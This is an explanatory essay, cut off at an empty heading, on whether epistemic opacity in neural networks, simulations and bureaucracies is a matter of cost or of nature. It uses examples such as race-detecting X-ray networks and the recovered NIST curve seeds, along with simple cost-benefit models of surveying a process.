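# Pragmatic and ontological opacity: whether a process is inscrutable because of cost or by nature

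## What it means for a process to be opaque

A process is epistemically opaque to someone who does not know its steps, even if they know what went in and what came out. The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys (1950–2022) introduced the term "epistemic opacity" to describe computer simulations, and it now comes up mostly in discussions of artificial intelligence. Philosophers disagree about what makes a process opaque. The opacity is pragmatic if following the steps would take more time, money or effort than the result justifies, and ontological if the obstacle lies in the process itself, so that no amount of resources would remove it. The philosopher Eric Schliesser drew the distinction in these terms in 2026.

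### A network whose weights anyone can print

Neural networks that identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray are an example of the problem. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained the networks to predict the race each patient had reported. Radiologists cannot do this, and most of them had assumed it was close to impossible. The networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays. The score is the chance that a network ranks a random patient of a given race above a random patient of another, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

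A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units called neurons. Each neuron adds up the numbers it receives, applies a simple fixed rule to the sum and passes the result on. A weight is a number that sets how much one neuron's output affects the next neuron. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. It repeatedly gives the network examples with known answers, measures the error in the network's answers, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Researchers then test the network on examples that were not used in training.

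The team had every weight and, with enough patience, could have redone every multiplication for a particular X-ray by hand. Yet they were "unable to isolate specific image features" that revealed the patient's race. Predicting race from body-mass index alone scored 0.55, and using age, sex, disease and body build together scored about 0.65. When they cut the images into nine squares, a single square worked almost as well as the whole picture in most cases. The networks still performed after the team had filtered out so much of the coarse structure that its radiologists could no longer tell they were looking at an X-ray.

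Later work gives part of the answer. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites earlier findings that the patient's position during the X-ray contributes a lot, and that a count of how many pixels have each shade of grey, which discards all the anatomy, is enough to identify race. *RadDiff* (2026) describes a new network trained on 15,000 chest X-rays, compares the White and Asian patients it classified most confidently, and concludes that non-biological cues explain most of the success. This conclusion is in slight tension with the 2022 results, because those networks still worked when all the training images came from one hospital or one type of machine. A cue may also be present in the images without a given network using it. Neither paper traces the steps inside the 2022 networks.

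A process can be opaque even when all of it is available to inspect. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a neural network that produces text and code, on a public website, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls it a "3T-class" model, meaning it has roughly three trillion weights. A person reading one weight per second nonstop would need about 95,000 years to read them all. A million people could share the job and finish in five weeks, but they would still not know why the model answers as it does.

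A program is algorithmically transparent when all its rules are written down and readable, even if nobody can follow a whole run. Neural networks meet this definition. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) grants that they are fully transparent in a plain mathematical sense, but adds that the mathematics mostly has no intelligible meaning in terms of the network's subject matter. Other writers use the term more strictly. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) counts the procedure for training a network as algorithmically transparent, because students write one as a class exercise, but not the trained network, because in general nobody can state the rule it has learned. Below, the term has only the first, weaker sense.

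### Humphreys's definition

The standard definition comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). A process is opaque to a knower X at time t unless X knows all of its "epistemically relevant elements" by then.

The process Humphreys had in mind was the computation that leads from a simulation's underlying model to its output. With a neural network, the process could be at least two things, which Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. One is the finished network's path from an input to an answer. The other is the training run that produced the network's particular weights. Someone could in principle understand one of these without understanding the other.

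On this definition, a process is always opaque to a particular person, not opaque in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) gives the example of how books are bound, which many readers don't understand but bookbinders presumably do.

The time matters because opacity can end. Scientists often run simulations because they cannot solve their model's equations exactly. Finding exact solutions would leave the physical system unchanged, but Humphreys says it would remove the opacity between the model and its application.

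The hardest part of the definition is "relevant elements", which Humphreys leaves fairly open. Which elements are relevant depends on the kind of process and can also depend on the person. One mathematician needs a step of a proof spelled out that another finds too trivial to mention. The clause matters a great deal for neural networks. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) argues that for many people the weights are the wrong kind of element, so knowing them would not make the system transparent to them. The X-ray networks could therefore be completely readable and still opaque, because a list of millions of numbers is no use to a doctor who wants to know what the network picked up on.

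The word "all" also makes the definition very broad, since not knowing one element is enough to make a process opaque. The encyclopedia entry quotes the philosopher Ramón Alvarado's complaint that calling a technology opaque in this sense says nothing interesting about it in particular. This seems right. Humphreys also had a narrower notion, essential opacity, for cases where the knower's nature makes it impossible to know all the elements.

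### Schliesser's version

Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, paraphrases the definition of opacity but also changes it. In this version, opacity is the inability to "surveil", or follow and check, the steps from a known input to a known and desirable output in time to be of use to the decision-maker or responsible agent.

Schliesser's wording adds a deadline, so a full explanation that arrives after the decision does not help. In Humphreys's definition, t is only the time at which somebody lacks the knowledge. Humphreys did think that time matters in practice, and he remarks in the same paper that a weather model would be useless for prediction if it took a million years to run, but he left this out of the definition.

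Whose ignorance counts depends on who the responsible agent is. A reader commenting on *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) objected that they did not know how their refrigerator or mountain bike worked either. Schliesser replied that opacity is relative to the responsible agent, so the answer depends on the circumstances. Another commenter added that when a bike part fails, experts can usually trace the failure to a manufacturing defect, and the cyclist's own ignorance doesn't matter.

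Schliesser also widens the range of processes to include social and natural ones as well as computational ones. His social example comes from Rousseau. The ruler of a large country cannot watch the whole population in real time, so the ruler appoints officials and then has trouble following what they do. His natural example is the many processes in people's own brains that they have no access to.

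Schliesser distinguishes pragmatic from ontological opacity almost in passing. He writes that the ignorance he describes is "pragmatic in character" and that one could model it as a trade-off between the benefit of the output and the cost of surveillance, then adds in brackets that "it's possible the opacity is not pragmatic, but ontological in character". An earlier post, *On How the Division of Intellectual Labor Becomes Self-Undermining*, has nearly the same sentence but makes the stronger claim, with "sometimes" in place of "it's possible". By June he expressly declines to say how far opacity comes from physical reality and how far it is "merely the result of a pragmatic cost-benefit analysis". He does say that at present neither users nor engineers can survey the steps of a large language model (a network like Kimi, trained on huge amounts of text) in real time, but that could be true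 whether the opacity is pragmatic or ontological.

### Letting the budget grow

Neither Humphreys nor Schliesser gives a test for telling the two kinds of opacity apart. The test below stays close to Schliesser's discussion of costs.

Whether a process is opaque depends on the responsible agent and what that agent needs to know about the process. The opacity is pragmatic if the agent could survey the process with enough resources, but the smallest sufficient amount is more than the result justifies. Resources here include money, staff, computing power and extra time before the decision. The opacity is ontological if no amount of resources would be enough.

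Bureaucracy is an easy case because, as D. S. Battistoli pointed out in a comment on Schliesser's June post, a ruler can always send an auditor afterwards to find out why the officials acted as they did. Witnesses may lie or forget, but the cost of an audit is roughly known, and governments regularly pay it.

Other cases are harder to classify. Suppose that a training run takes 10^25 arithmetic operations, a realistic number for a large language model, and that surveying it means checking every operation by hand. If all eight billion people alive checked one operation per second without stopping, they would need about 40 million years. So c is finite, but nobody could ever complete the survey. Strictly applied, the test classifies this opacity as pragmatic, but to anyone who has to make a decision it looks a lot like the ontological kind. The main views disagree on, among other things, whether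 to treat such a survey as impractical or impossible.

The test can also only establish that opacity is pragmatic, which it does when somebody manages to survey the process. Failed attempts, however many, show only that c is higher than the resources spent so far. Showing that opacity is ontological requires an argument about the process itself, ideally a proof that it is opaque to every possible knower at every time, which the philosophers Boge and Grünke call fundamental opacity. We therefore learn little from the 2022 team's failure about which kind of opacity their networks had. We learn slightly more from the later findings about patient position and shades of grey, which suggest that at least part of the explanation could be found with enough resources.

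The size of c depends heavily on what the agent needs to know. If the relevant elements are the individual multiplications, a computer can easily list them for one X-ray, so c is tiny. If they are the features of the image that made the difference, nobody knows what c is. Two people can apply the same test to the same network and get different answers because they have different elements in mind.

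### Secrecy and lack of training

People also call a system opaque for reasons that have little to do with any of this. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the characteristics of machine learning algorithms and their scale. In *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, Schliesser objects that Burrell never defines opacity itself, and identifies opacity from the third source as a variant of what Humphreys meant.

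Strictly speaking, Humphreys's definition covers all of these. A customer whose bank hides its credit-scoring program does not know the relevant elements, and neither does a customer who has the program but cannot read code. But somebody else may already know the steps, and a court order, a programming course or a hired expert might be enough for the customer to learn them. Nobody knew the steps in the X-ray networks, even though the team had the weights, the training data and the expertise. It therefore makes sense to set secrecy and illiteracy aside before asking whether opacity is pragmatic or ontological. Otherwise the budget test would classify a great many systems as pragmatically opaque just because somebody could buy the source code.

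### What turns on the answer

In the same post, Schliesser advises that policy should take the source of the opacity into account, and the X-ray case shows why. Suppose that a hospital wants to use a network that may be picking up on race. If the opacity is a matter of cost, the hospital or its regulator can fund better tools for looking inside the network or wait until such tools get cheaper, and complying with a law that requires an explanation takes money and time. If the opacity lies in the nature of the process, that spending is wasted and no one can comply with the law. The hospital or regulator can still test the network from the outside, on patients whose diagnosis doctors already know, or restrict what it may decide. Gichoya and colleagues recommended outside tests of this sort, in the form of performance audits by race, sex and age, after they had failed to isolate the signal. A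 regulator who mistakes an expensive explanation for an impossible one will give up on research that might have worked, and one who makes the opposite mistake may approve a system on the promise of an explanation that never comes.

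## The view that opacity is a cost

According to the cost view, all or nearly all opacity is pragmatic, because the people responsible for a process have better uses for their time and money than following its steps. Schliesser proposes a trade-off between benefit and cost but does not write it out as a model. A lot of everyday ignorance fits the cost view. For example, most people have never checked how their bank works out the interest on their savings, though they could do the arithmetic.

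If the view is right, opacity should disappear once a process becomes easy enough to survey, even if the process itself stays the same. The best evidence for the view therefore comes from cases where the effort needed to survey a process has changed, or where two large processes take very different amounts of effort to survey.

### Prony, Smith and Rousseau

One of Schliesser's historical examples is an enormous process that was not opaque. During the French Revolution, Gaspard de Prony organised a workforce of human computers, people who did arithmetic by hand, to produce giant mathematical tables for the new decimal system. Prony got the idea of dividing the work from Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* (1776), and the English inventor Charles Babbage later used Prony's arrangement as a template for a calculating machine. According to *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of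 Labor*, each computer needed to understand only one step, while a master mathematician could in principle check every step.

The steps were simple. In a table of squares (1, 4, 9, 16, 25), the gaps between entries are 3, 5, 7 and 9, each 2 larger than the last. Someone who can only add can therefore continue the table forever, by adding 2 to the last gap to get 11 and then adding 11 to 25 to get 36. Logarithms need more columns of gaps, but the work is still mostly addition. An error in one sum also spoils the entries after it, so a mathematician can usually detect it by working out a distant entry independently. The tables took a great deal of labour to produce but much less to check.

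Smith's own example, at the other extreme, is the belongings of an ordinary day labourer and everyone who had some small part in making them. The number of people, he writes, "exceeds all computation". A supervisor in Smith's pin factory can watch most of the operations from one room, but nobody can do that for a whole economy. Still, the number is finite, and Schliesser accepts that Smith need not mean, in this passage, that the process is opaque in principle. A clothing company that wants to know who picked its cotton can send inspectors to the farms. Inspections are expensive, and a company is more likely to pay for them once a scandal or a new law means that not knowing would cost it even more.

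The theologian William Paley used the same phrase in 1802 about the mechanisms of nature. Schliesser points out that the atheist Paley was arguing against takes nature to be infinite, so that it literally exceeds all computation. The phrase can describe a computation that is very large or one that is impossible, and the cost view covers only the first case.

Rousseau's ruler pays officials to carry out surveillance, and then has to pay somebody to watch the officials. Companies have similar expenses, and Schliesser notes that quality control for a mass-produced product may cost as much as making and packaging it. So people sometimes pay for scrutiny even when it is expensive, depending on what they stand to lose.

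### Newman on badly built software

The examples so far leave open whether computer programs are more like Prony's tables or Smith's economy. Newman (2015), in *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*, argues that simulations could be like Prony's tables if their developers adopted good software engineering practice. Newman attributes whatever opacity simulations have to the failure to do so, in reply to Humphreys, who had traced it to the limits of the human knower.

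The argument starts from the fact that programmers make mistakes. Good engineers plan for this by dividing a large program into components that one person can understand, with clear rules for how the components interact. Someone who suspects a fault can then narrow it down to a component without following a whole run of the program. Developers in a hurry skip this work and patch things together until the program runs. They take on what programmers call technical debt, saving effort now but spending more later on errors and difficult repairs.

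Some philosophers hold that when a climate model fails to match the data, scientists cannot trace the failure to any particular assumption, so they have to accept or reject the model as a whole. These philosophers call this confirmation holism. Newman thinks it is a symptom of technical debt, and that the nature of complex models does not make it inevitable.

Research on ordinary commercial software gives this some support. Li and colleagues studied the defect records of six releases of one large system over 17 years. Defects that spanned several components took more than 20 times as many changes to fix as defects in a single component, and were six to eight times as likely to survive into the next release. About 80% of these multi-component defects were concentrated in 20% of the components. This suggests that a program's design greatly affects how hard it is to find out what went wrong.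 However, the study covers only one system, which is not a simulation. When Pipitone and Easterbrook compared three climate models with three open-source projects, the climate models did well on defects relative to size, though the two groups may record defects differently. A program can also have few known defects and still be very hard to understand.

Newman's argument fits the cost view well because it shows how the cost of a survey depends on earlier decisions. Suppose a clear design adds $30,000 to the cost of a program and cuts the cost of each later survey from $50,000 to $10,000. A single survey recovers the money. But a team that expects nobody to survey the program will save the $30,000, and everyone who comes later will then find the program too expensive to check. In a similar example from aviation, Schliesser observes that large language models so far have no equivalent of the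 flight recorders that airliners carry so that investigators can reconstruct a crash, and wonders whether one is even possible.

It is less clear how much of this applies to neural networks. Newman is writing about programs whose parts people design, but nobody designs a network's weights, so an engineer can write well-organised training code and still produce a network that nobody understands. To extend the argument, someone would have to show that a better way of building networks makes them surveyable with reasonable effort, which Newman's evidence about software doesn't do.

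### When a survey is worth its price

A simple version of Schliesser's trade-off needs four quantities. Let p be the chance that the process contains a serious fault, d the chance that a survey finds the fault if there is one, L the loss that the agent avoids by finding it, and c the cost of the survey. On average, a survey saves p × d × L. An agent who cares only about the average outcome should survey when

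p × d × L > c.

Suppose a company relies on a computation with a million steps. There is a 2% chance of a fault, which would cost the company $1,000,000, and a survey of every step would have a 90% chance of finding it. The survey is worth 0.02 × 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $18,000, so the break-even price is $0.018 a step. If checking a step costs $0.05, the survey costs $50,000 and the company should not do it. If the price drops to $0.01, the survey costs $10,000 and the company should do it. The computation is therefore pragmatically opaque at the higher price but not at the lower one, even though its steps are the same.

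Whether the survey is worth paying for depends on the stakes as well as the price. At $0.05 a step, a company that would lose $5,000,000 gains $90,000 on average from the survey and should pay for it. The same software can therefore be pragmatically opaque to one company and not to another.

The inequality leaves out the option of not using the process. Whether that option is best depends on the benefit of the output, B. Assume that the company can repair any fault it finds for free. Using the process without a survey is worth B minus an average loss of $20,000. Using it after a survey is worth B minus both the cost of the survey and the $2,000 average loss from faults the survey misses. If B is $15,000, the options compare as follows.

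| Option | Average value at $0.05 a step | Average value at $0.01 a step |
|---|---|---|
| Use it without a survey | −$5,000 | −$5,000 |
| Survey it, then use it | −$37,000 | $3,000 |
| Do not use it | $0 | $0 |

When checking is expensive, the company should do without the process, and when checking is cheap, it should survey the process and use it. If B is $100,000 instead and checking costs $0.05 a step, the best choice is to use the process without surveying it, which is worth $80,000 on average, compared with $48,000 with a survey. The main attraction of the cost view may be that it explains why people rely on opaque processes precisely when the outputs are valuable, without assuming that they are careless.

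Ignorance that is sensible for one agent can be bad for others, however. Suppose the company would bear only $200,000 of the million-dollar loss and its customers would bear the rest. The survey is then worth only $3,600 to the company, which won't pay $10,000 for it, although it would be worth $18,000 to the company and its customers together. Making the company liable for the whole loss would change its decision. The model covers this case as long as we specify whose losses L includes.

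The hardest quantity to determine is probably d, because it depends on surveying the right steps. Checking every multiplication in a chest X-ray network would not reveal whether it was using a patient's race to reach a diagnosis, because it could do so with every multiplication correct. For that purpose d would be close to zero, and even a very cheap survey would waste money.

### Checking a sample of the steps

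An auditor can check a random sample of the steps instead of all of them. How well this works depends on how common the faults are.

If 1% of the steps are faulty, a random check misses with probability 0.99, and n independent checks all miss with probability 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so 299 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty step. At $0.05 each, they cost less than $15. The number of checks needed would be about the same for a billion steps as for a million. If the auditor checks 299 steps and finds nothing wrong, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the steps are faulty.

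Sampling saves almost nothing when only one step in a million is faulty. Checking k different steps finds the fault with probability k divided by a million, so a 95% chance of finding it takes 950,000 checks, which cost $47,500. Checking half of the steps costs half as much as a full survey and brings half the expected benefit, so if the full survey isn't worth the money, a partial one isn't either.

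Both figures assume that the auditor always recognises a faulty step on seeing it. If they recognise it only 90% of the time, the number of checks needed rises from 299 to 332. The effect is larger for the single fault, because even checking all million steps once gives only a 90% chance of finding it.

This makes the cost view more plausible for some processes than for others. A ruler who worries that officials routinely take bribes can learn a lot from a few hundred random audits, but the same audits are almost useless for finding one official who is planning a coup. Checking a computer program is often like the second case, since one wrong instruction can ruin the output. Sampling also works only if the steps can be judged separately. If the problem is in how they combine, every sampled step may look fine.

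### Verification and attention in economics

Economists have studied similar trade-offs for decades. In a 1979 paper on what he called costly state verification, Robert Townsend analysed contracts in which one party sees the outcome for free and the other must pay to learn it.

In the standard example, a bakery takes out a loan, and only the baker knows how much the bakery earned. The lender can send an accountant to check for $5,000. Checking every year would be wasteful, but if the lender never checked, the baker could falsely claim to have too little to repay. A better contract sets a fixed repayment, say $100,000. If the baker pays it, the lender doesn't check, because the lender is owed the same amount whether the bakery earned $120,000 or $190,000. If the baker pays less, the lender sends the accountant and takes whatever money there is. The baker then has no reason to lie, and in most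 years nobody pays for an accountant. Townsend also noted that auditing at random can be cheaper than following a fixed rule.

The lender in this contract is reasonably ignorant most of the time, because the threat of an audit achieves much of what an audit would. This arrangement suits Rousseau's officials, who know what they did and can fear an audit, but it suits neural networks less well. Townsend's baker already knows the truth and only needs a reason to reveal it, whereas Schliesser notes that a language model has no clear access to its own workings. A contract cannot bring out the steps of a process when nobody on the other side knows them.

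Christopher Sims's 2003 theory of rational inattention holds that people have a limited capacity to take in information, even when it is free and public, so they choose what to attend to. Sims measured attention in bits, the unit of Claude Shannon's information theory. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers, and three bits settle one with eight.

A shopkeeper's estimate of next month's costs might typically be off by about $8. In the standard case, where the uncertainty follows a bell curve, each bit of attention can at best halve that error, from $8 to $4, then to $2 and then to $1. Suppose each dollar of error costs the shopkeeper a dollar, and each bit takes $1.50 worth of effort. (Sims gave people a fixed capacity, but a price per bit makes the arithmetic simpler.) The first two bits are worth the effort because they save $4 and $2. The third would save only $1, so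 the shopkeeper chooses to stop after two and accept a typical error of $2. More attention could never eliminate the error, because each further bit only halves it.

Rational inattention explains why publishing something doesn't make it transparent in practice. A company can put all of a network's weights online, and people will still sensibly ignore nearly all of them. But if someone knows a program and its input, every later step follows from what they know, so by Shannon's measure learning the steps takes zero bits. Working them out could still take a computer a year. Sims's theory covers the cost of taking in facts but not the cost of drawing conclusions from them, which is most of the cost for computer simulations.

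### The elliptic-curve seeds

A recent case from cryptography shows how quickly the effort a survey takes can change. Websites and other systems use elliptic curves to create digital signatures, which prove that a message comes from the holder of a secret key. These curves have equations of the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, where the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number. Almost any b should be safe, but Cook (2026) explains in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that someone could in principle engineer a value that weakens the encryption.

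The US standards agency NIST published a set of these curves in 2000. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied a number called a seed for each curve. A hash function, which scrambles its input beyond recognition, turned each seed into a value used to calculate b, so the NSA could not simply pick a convenient b. But it could have tried huge numbers of seeds until one produced a curve with a secret weakness, and it never explained where the seeds came from. People had some reason to be suspicious, since the NSA had put a backdoor into another standard, a random number generator.

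The steps were simple, but the people who carried them out forgot them. Jerry Solinas of the NSA remembered hashing a joke sentence, something like "Jerry deserves a raise", but he lost it when his computer was replaced or upgraded. He tried every similar phrase he could think of, and none matched. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes a recollection that a colleague, Bob Reiter, wrote the code and did not remember the details either. Solinas died in early 2023. That October, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, the engineer Valsorda offered $12,288 for the sentence, or triple that if the winner gave it to charity. He encouraged password crackers to look for it but warned that the recollections could be wrong.

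They were wrong. In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of the company's AI model, Claude, without mentioning the joke sentence. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Claude solved it in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator available on many computers. The NSA's program had started the generator with the current time in seconds, drawn 20 bytes at a time, and tested each batch until one gave a suitable curve. For P-256, one of the most widely used curves, the starting time was 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd batch.

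Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reports writing a new program that follows the same recipe and confirming the result. The recipe produces roughly twice as many usable seeds as NIST published, including one for P-256 that came up earlier in the same run, and nobody knows why the NSA's program skipped the others.

The process may still be opaque under Humphreys's definition, which requires all the relevant steps to be known. But the answer is good enough to settle the main worry. Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA had been free to choose any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 candidates after it, it would have had only about 30 bits of freedom, or roughly a billion options. The most worrying technique that cryptographers had described needed 70 bits, about a trillion times as many options. Ruling out that technique did not require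 knowing why the program had skipped half of the seeds.

The case is good evidence for the cost view. What happened in 1997 and 1998 had not changed, but in October 2026 an AI model needed less than half an hour to find it out. The hard part had been thinking of the right possibility to test, and the story about the joke sentence had sent people in the wrong direction. Computing power was probably a smaller obstacle, because two years contain about 63 million seconds, which is not many starting times for a modern computer to try. Cook says the search took a lot of brute force, along with some cleverness in coming up with possibilities.

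The benefits were also of the kind the model includes. Most specialists already trusted the curves, so p was small, but a great many systems relied on them, so L was very large. Doubt itself also did harm. Cook says that suspicion had held back adoption of the curves, and Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, writes that such doubt gradually weakens trust in the internet's infrastructure.

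### Prices that nobody knows in advance

The seeds also show a weakness in the view. In 2023 nobody could have said what c was. The bounty shows what the answer was worth to its sponsors, but it doesn't estimate the cost of finding it. If the NSA had taken the seeds from a physical source of noise and kept no records, nobody could have recovered their origin at any cost. Outsiders could not tell whether this had happened, so anyone deciding whether to join the search could not have put a reliable value for c into the inequality.

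The model can deal with some of this by treating the survey as a gamble. Suppose the company for which a survey is worth $18,000 could fund a $5,000 research project that has a chance q of delivering one. The project is worth funding if q × $18,000 is more than $5,000, which means q must be above about 28%. The company can also pay in stages and stop if the results are discouraging. People already fund research more or less this way.

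It works only if the agent has a reasonable idea of q, though. People who searched for the joke sentence could have assigned careful probabilities to thousands of phrases, but this would not have helped, because the right answer was not a phrase. The model can handle uncertainty about possibilities the agent has thought of, but if the right one isn't among them, the calculation still gives an answer, which may be badly wrong.

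Estimating p raises a similar problem. A company usually estimates the chance of a fault from its experience with similar processes, but a new kind of process has no track record. The company cannot look inside to get a better estimate, because it needs the estimate to decide whether to look inside. It can make a first estimate from spot checks or tests of the output, neither of which requires following every step. These reveal common faults quickly but provide very little information about rare ones, so the objection is strongest where the fault is rare and the loss is enormous.

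The cost can also rise. Schliesser expects this to happen at the frontier of mathematics as AI systems solve the easier problems, because fewer people will understand the area around each new answer well enough to check it. The model can allow for this by using a different c each year, but a rising cost undermines the version of the cost view on which everyone can wait for the tools to improve.

Infinite costs are a difficulty for the cost view. Setting c to infinity makes the inequality correctly imply that a survey is not worth doing, but the explanation is then whatever makes the survey impossible, which is the subject of the ontological view. The cost view cannot explain such cases, so its defenders have to argue that they are rare or don't exist. Costs that are finite but too high for anyone to meet are harder to classify.

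### Monitors that need monitoring

Schliesser adds that the tools people use to survey an opaque process may be opaque themselves. A ruler who distrusts the officials can appoint inspectors to watch them, or can use a census or street cameras to make the population easier to read directly. Either way, somebody then has to follow the workings of a new organisation or machine. Schliesser calls the opacity of the officials "second-order" and that of the new arrangements "third-order", and expects the same to happen with machines that check AI systems.

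People seldom need perfect monitors. If every monitor needed a perfect monitor of its own, no survey could ever be complete. With some made-up numbers, the model shows where the sequence of monitors stops. Suppose the company's survey tool works 80% of the time and finds nothing when it is broken, which lowers the survey's value from $18,000 to $14,400. A second tool that catches and repairs 80% of the first one's breakdowns raises the value to $17,280, a gain of $2,880. A third tool that removes 80% of the remaining breakdowns adds $576. If each extra tool costs $1,000, the company should buy the second tool but not the third. Schliesser makes much the same point in words, listing diminishing returns among the limits on the growth of monitoring.

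So the cost view can account for the regress if the monitors fail independently. If the two tools share a blind spot, because the same people built them or because they learned from the same data, the second may catch none of the breakdowns that matter. The company will then pay for two tools and get the protection of one, while believing that it has more. The formula still holds, but the company needs to know how much the failures overlap, which it can find out only by learning something about how the tools work.

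People also change their behaviour when they know someone is watching. Officials may learn which records the inspectors read and move the bribes elsewhere, so d falls over time. Townsend's approach is better suited to this than the simple inequality because it accounts for the other party's incentives from the start.

Schliesser's last worry is that the staff who do the monitoring may lose the skills it requires, or never acquire them, if machines take over the work on which people used to learn. Each organisation that automates this work saves money but makes future surveys a little more expensive for everyone. This expense could be included in the model as a cost of automating, but an organisation making its own calculation has little reason to count it, since most of it will fall on others.

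## The view that opacity comes from the limits of the knower

The cost view does not itself explain opacity when nobody could survey every relevant step of a process, whatever their resources. Humphreys thought most computer simulations were like this because of the limits of the human mind. He called a process essentially opaque to a knower X when "the nature of X" rules out knowing every relevant step. Ramón Alvarado's *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (2021) groups this account with others that attribute opacity to the person's limitations.

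The definition of essential opacity, unlike that of ordinary opacity, does not refer to a time. A student who cannot follow a proof today may follow it next year, but no amount of study will enable humans to follow a process that is essentially opaque to them. A being with a different nature might still follow the same process easily, so essential opacity is weaker than ontological opacity.

### The argument from simulation

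A simulation computes an output from a model, usually a set of equations, in a long series of steps. An error in one step can spoil the output, so anyone who wanted to justify the result completely would have to examine every step. Humphreys says that the computations are so fast and complex that "no human or group of humans can in practice" reproduce or understand them, and concludes that they are essentially opaque to us. He doesn't spell out the point about errors, but he needs something like it to make every step relevant. Newman replies that better-organised software would cure the problem. Such software makes faults easier to find, but it leaves about as many steps to examine.

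Humphreys dates the change to the mid-1940s, when scientists first ran Monte Carlo methods (calculations that rely on random numbers) on electronic computers. Before then, people had carried out the steps from theory to application themselves. Large research teams also produce results that no single member fully understands, but Humphreys insists that the opacity of simulations has a very different source, presumably because each part of a team's work has somebody who understands it.

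Humphreys calls the resulting problem the anthropocentric predicament. Philosophers from Locke and Kant onwards mostly assumed that humans do science and possess the knowledge it produces. Humphreys argues that non-human authorities are now better than human ones in a growing number of fields, and that people have to work out how to understand and evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities. People have always had to see the world from a human perspective, but their theories used to be made for human minds. The designers of a simulation now have to compromise between what suits the machine and what suits its users. Humphreys calls this situation the hybrid scenario and contrasts it with a fully automated science, in which human limits would no longer matter.

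### How long the steps would take

Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, give the example of ATLAS, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. ATLAS uses software to simulate particle collisions and the detector's response to them. About a million lines of code can be relevant to a full simulation, and compiling the code into machine instructions may increase this to 100 million lines. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 32 years to read them all without a break.

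Someone who read for 2,000 hours a year would need 139 years, which is longer than anyone has lived. But 139 people could finish in a year, and at $100,000 each, they would cost about $14 million, which is not very much for a large physics experiment. This estimate is too low, because the computer may execute the same line billions of times in a run, so following the run would take longer than reading the code. Reading every line also would not reveal how the many physical models and parameter choices affect one another, which Boge and Grünke consider the main source of the opacity.

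The numbers are larger for a language model. Suppose a network uses all of its 100 billion weights to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. Each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so each token needs about 2 × 10^11 operations. A person doing one operation a second by hand would need over 6,000 years to produce one token. A million people sharing the work perfectly would need a little over two days for one token and more than six years for an answer of 1,000 tokens.

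The arithmetic behind these examples is simple. If k people each check r steps a second for T seconds, together they can check

k × r × T

steps. One person checking a step every second for 60 years would get through about 1.9 billion. So producing one token by hand is impossible for an individual, while for an organisation it is merely very expensive.

Computers change the result far more than crowds do, because they raise r from one step a second to billions or more. A computer in a data centre can produce the token in a fraction of a second and could record every operation. Whether anyone would then know the steps is less clear. Even after the million people had finished, each would have done 200,000 sums and nobody would know all of them. If the knower has to be a single mind, sharing the work doesn't help. But Humphreys says that groups can't follow the steps either, so he can't base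 his argument on the limits of a single mind.

### In practice, not in principle

Humphreys would probably object to imagining a million people who never sleep or make mistakes. He wanted philosophers of science to ask what is possible in practice, and he criticised colleagues who imagined calculators without limits, calling such suggestions a "philosophical fantasy". His targets included a passage in Frigg and Reiss's *The Philosophy of Simulation* about a future computer that could calculate all the states of a simulation "in no time at all", and the philosopher Manfred Stöckler's remark that, in principle, people could work out anything in a simulation without computers.

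His reason is that practical limits determine how scientists work. Quantum mechanics is the basic theory of molecules, but chemists can calculate energy levels directly from it only for the smallest molecules. They therefore use approximations for the rest, and their choice depends heavily on what their computers can handle. A philosopher who assumed unlimited computing power could not explain these choices.

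Humphreys accepts that philosophers must idealise to some extent. He compares the problem with economics, where some researchers have replaced perfectly rational agents with more realistic ones. He also allows arguments about what is possible in principle when they are used to show that something is unknowable.

This makes the word "impossible" in his definition hard to interpret. His evidence that simulations are essentially opaque concerns what people can do in practice, so the impossibility should be practical too. But a practical impossibility can end when somebody builds a better machine, whereas "the nature of X" suggests something more permanent. Schliesser's paraphrase in *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* allows both readings, describing the inability as "practical or in principle".

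If we apply the budget test strictly, much of what Humphreys calls essential opacity is pragmatic, because enough people and computers could check the steps. Humphreys could reply that a budget that grows without limit is as unrealistic as a computer that needs no time. This seems a fair objection to the test, but it supports a claim about the resources people currently have at least as well as one about their nature.

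### A new function for the double pendulum

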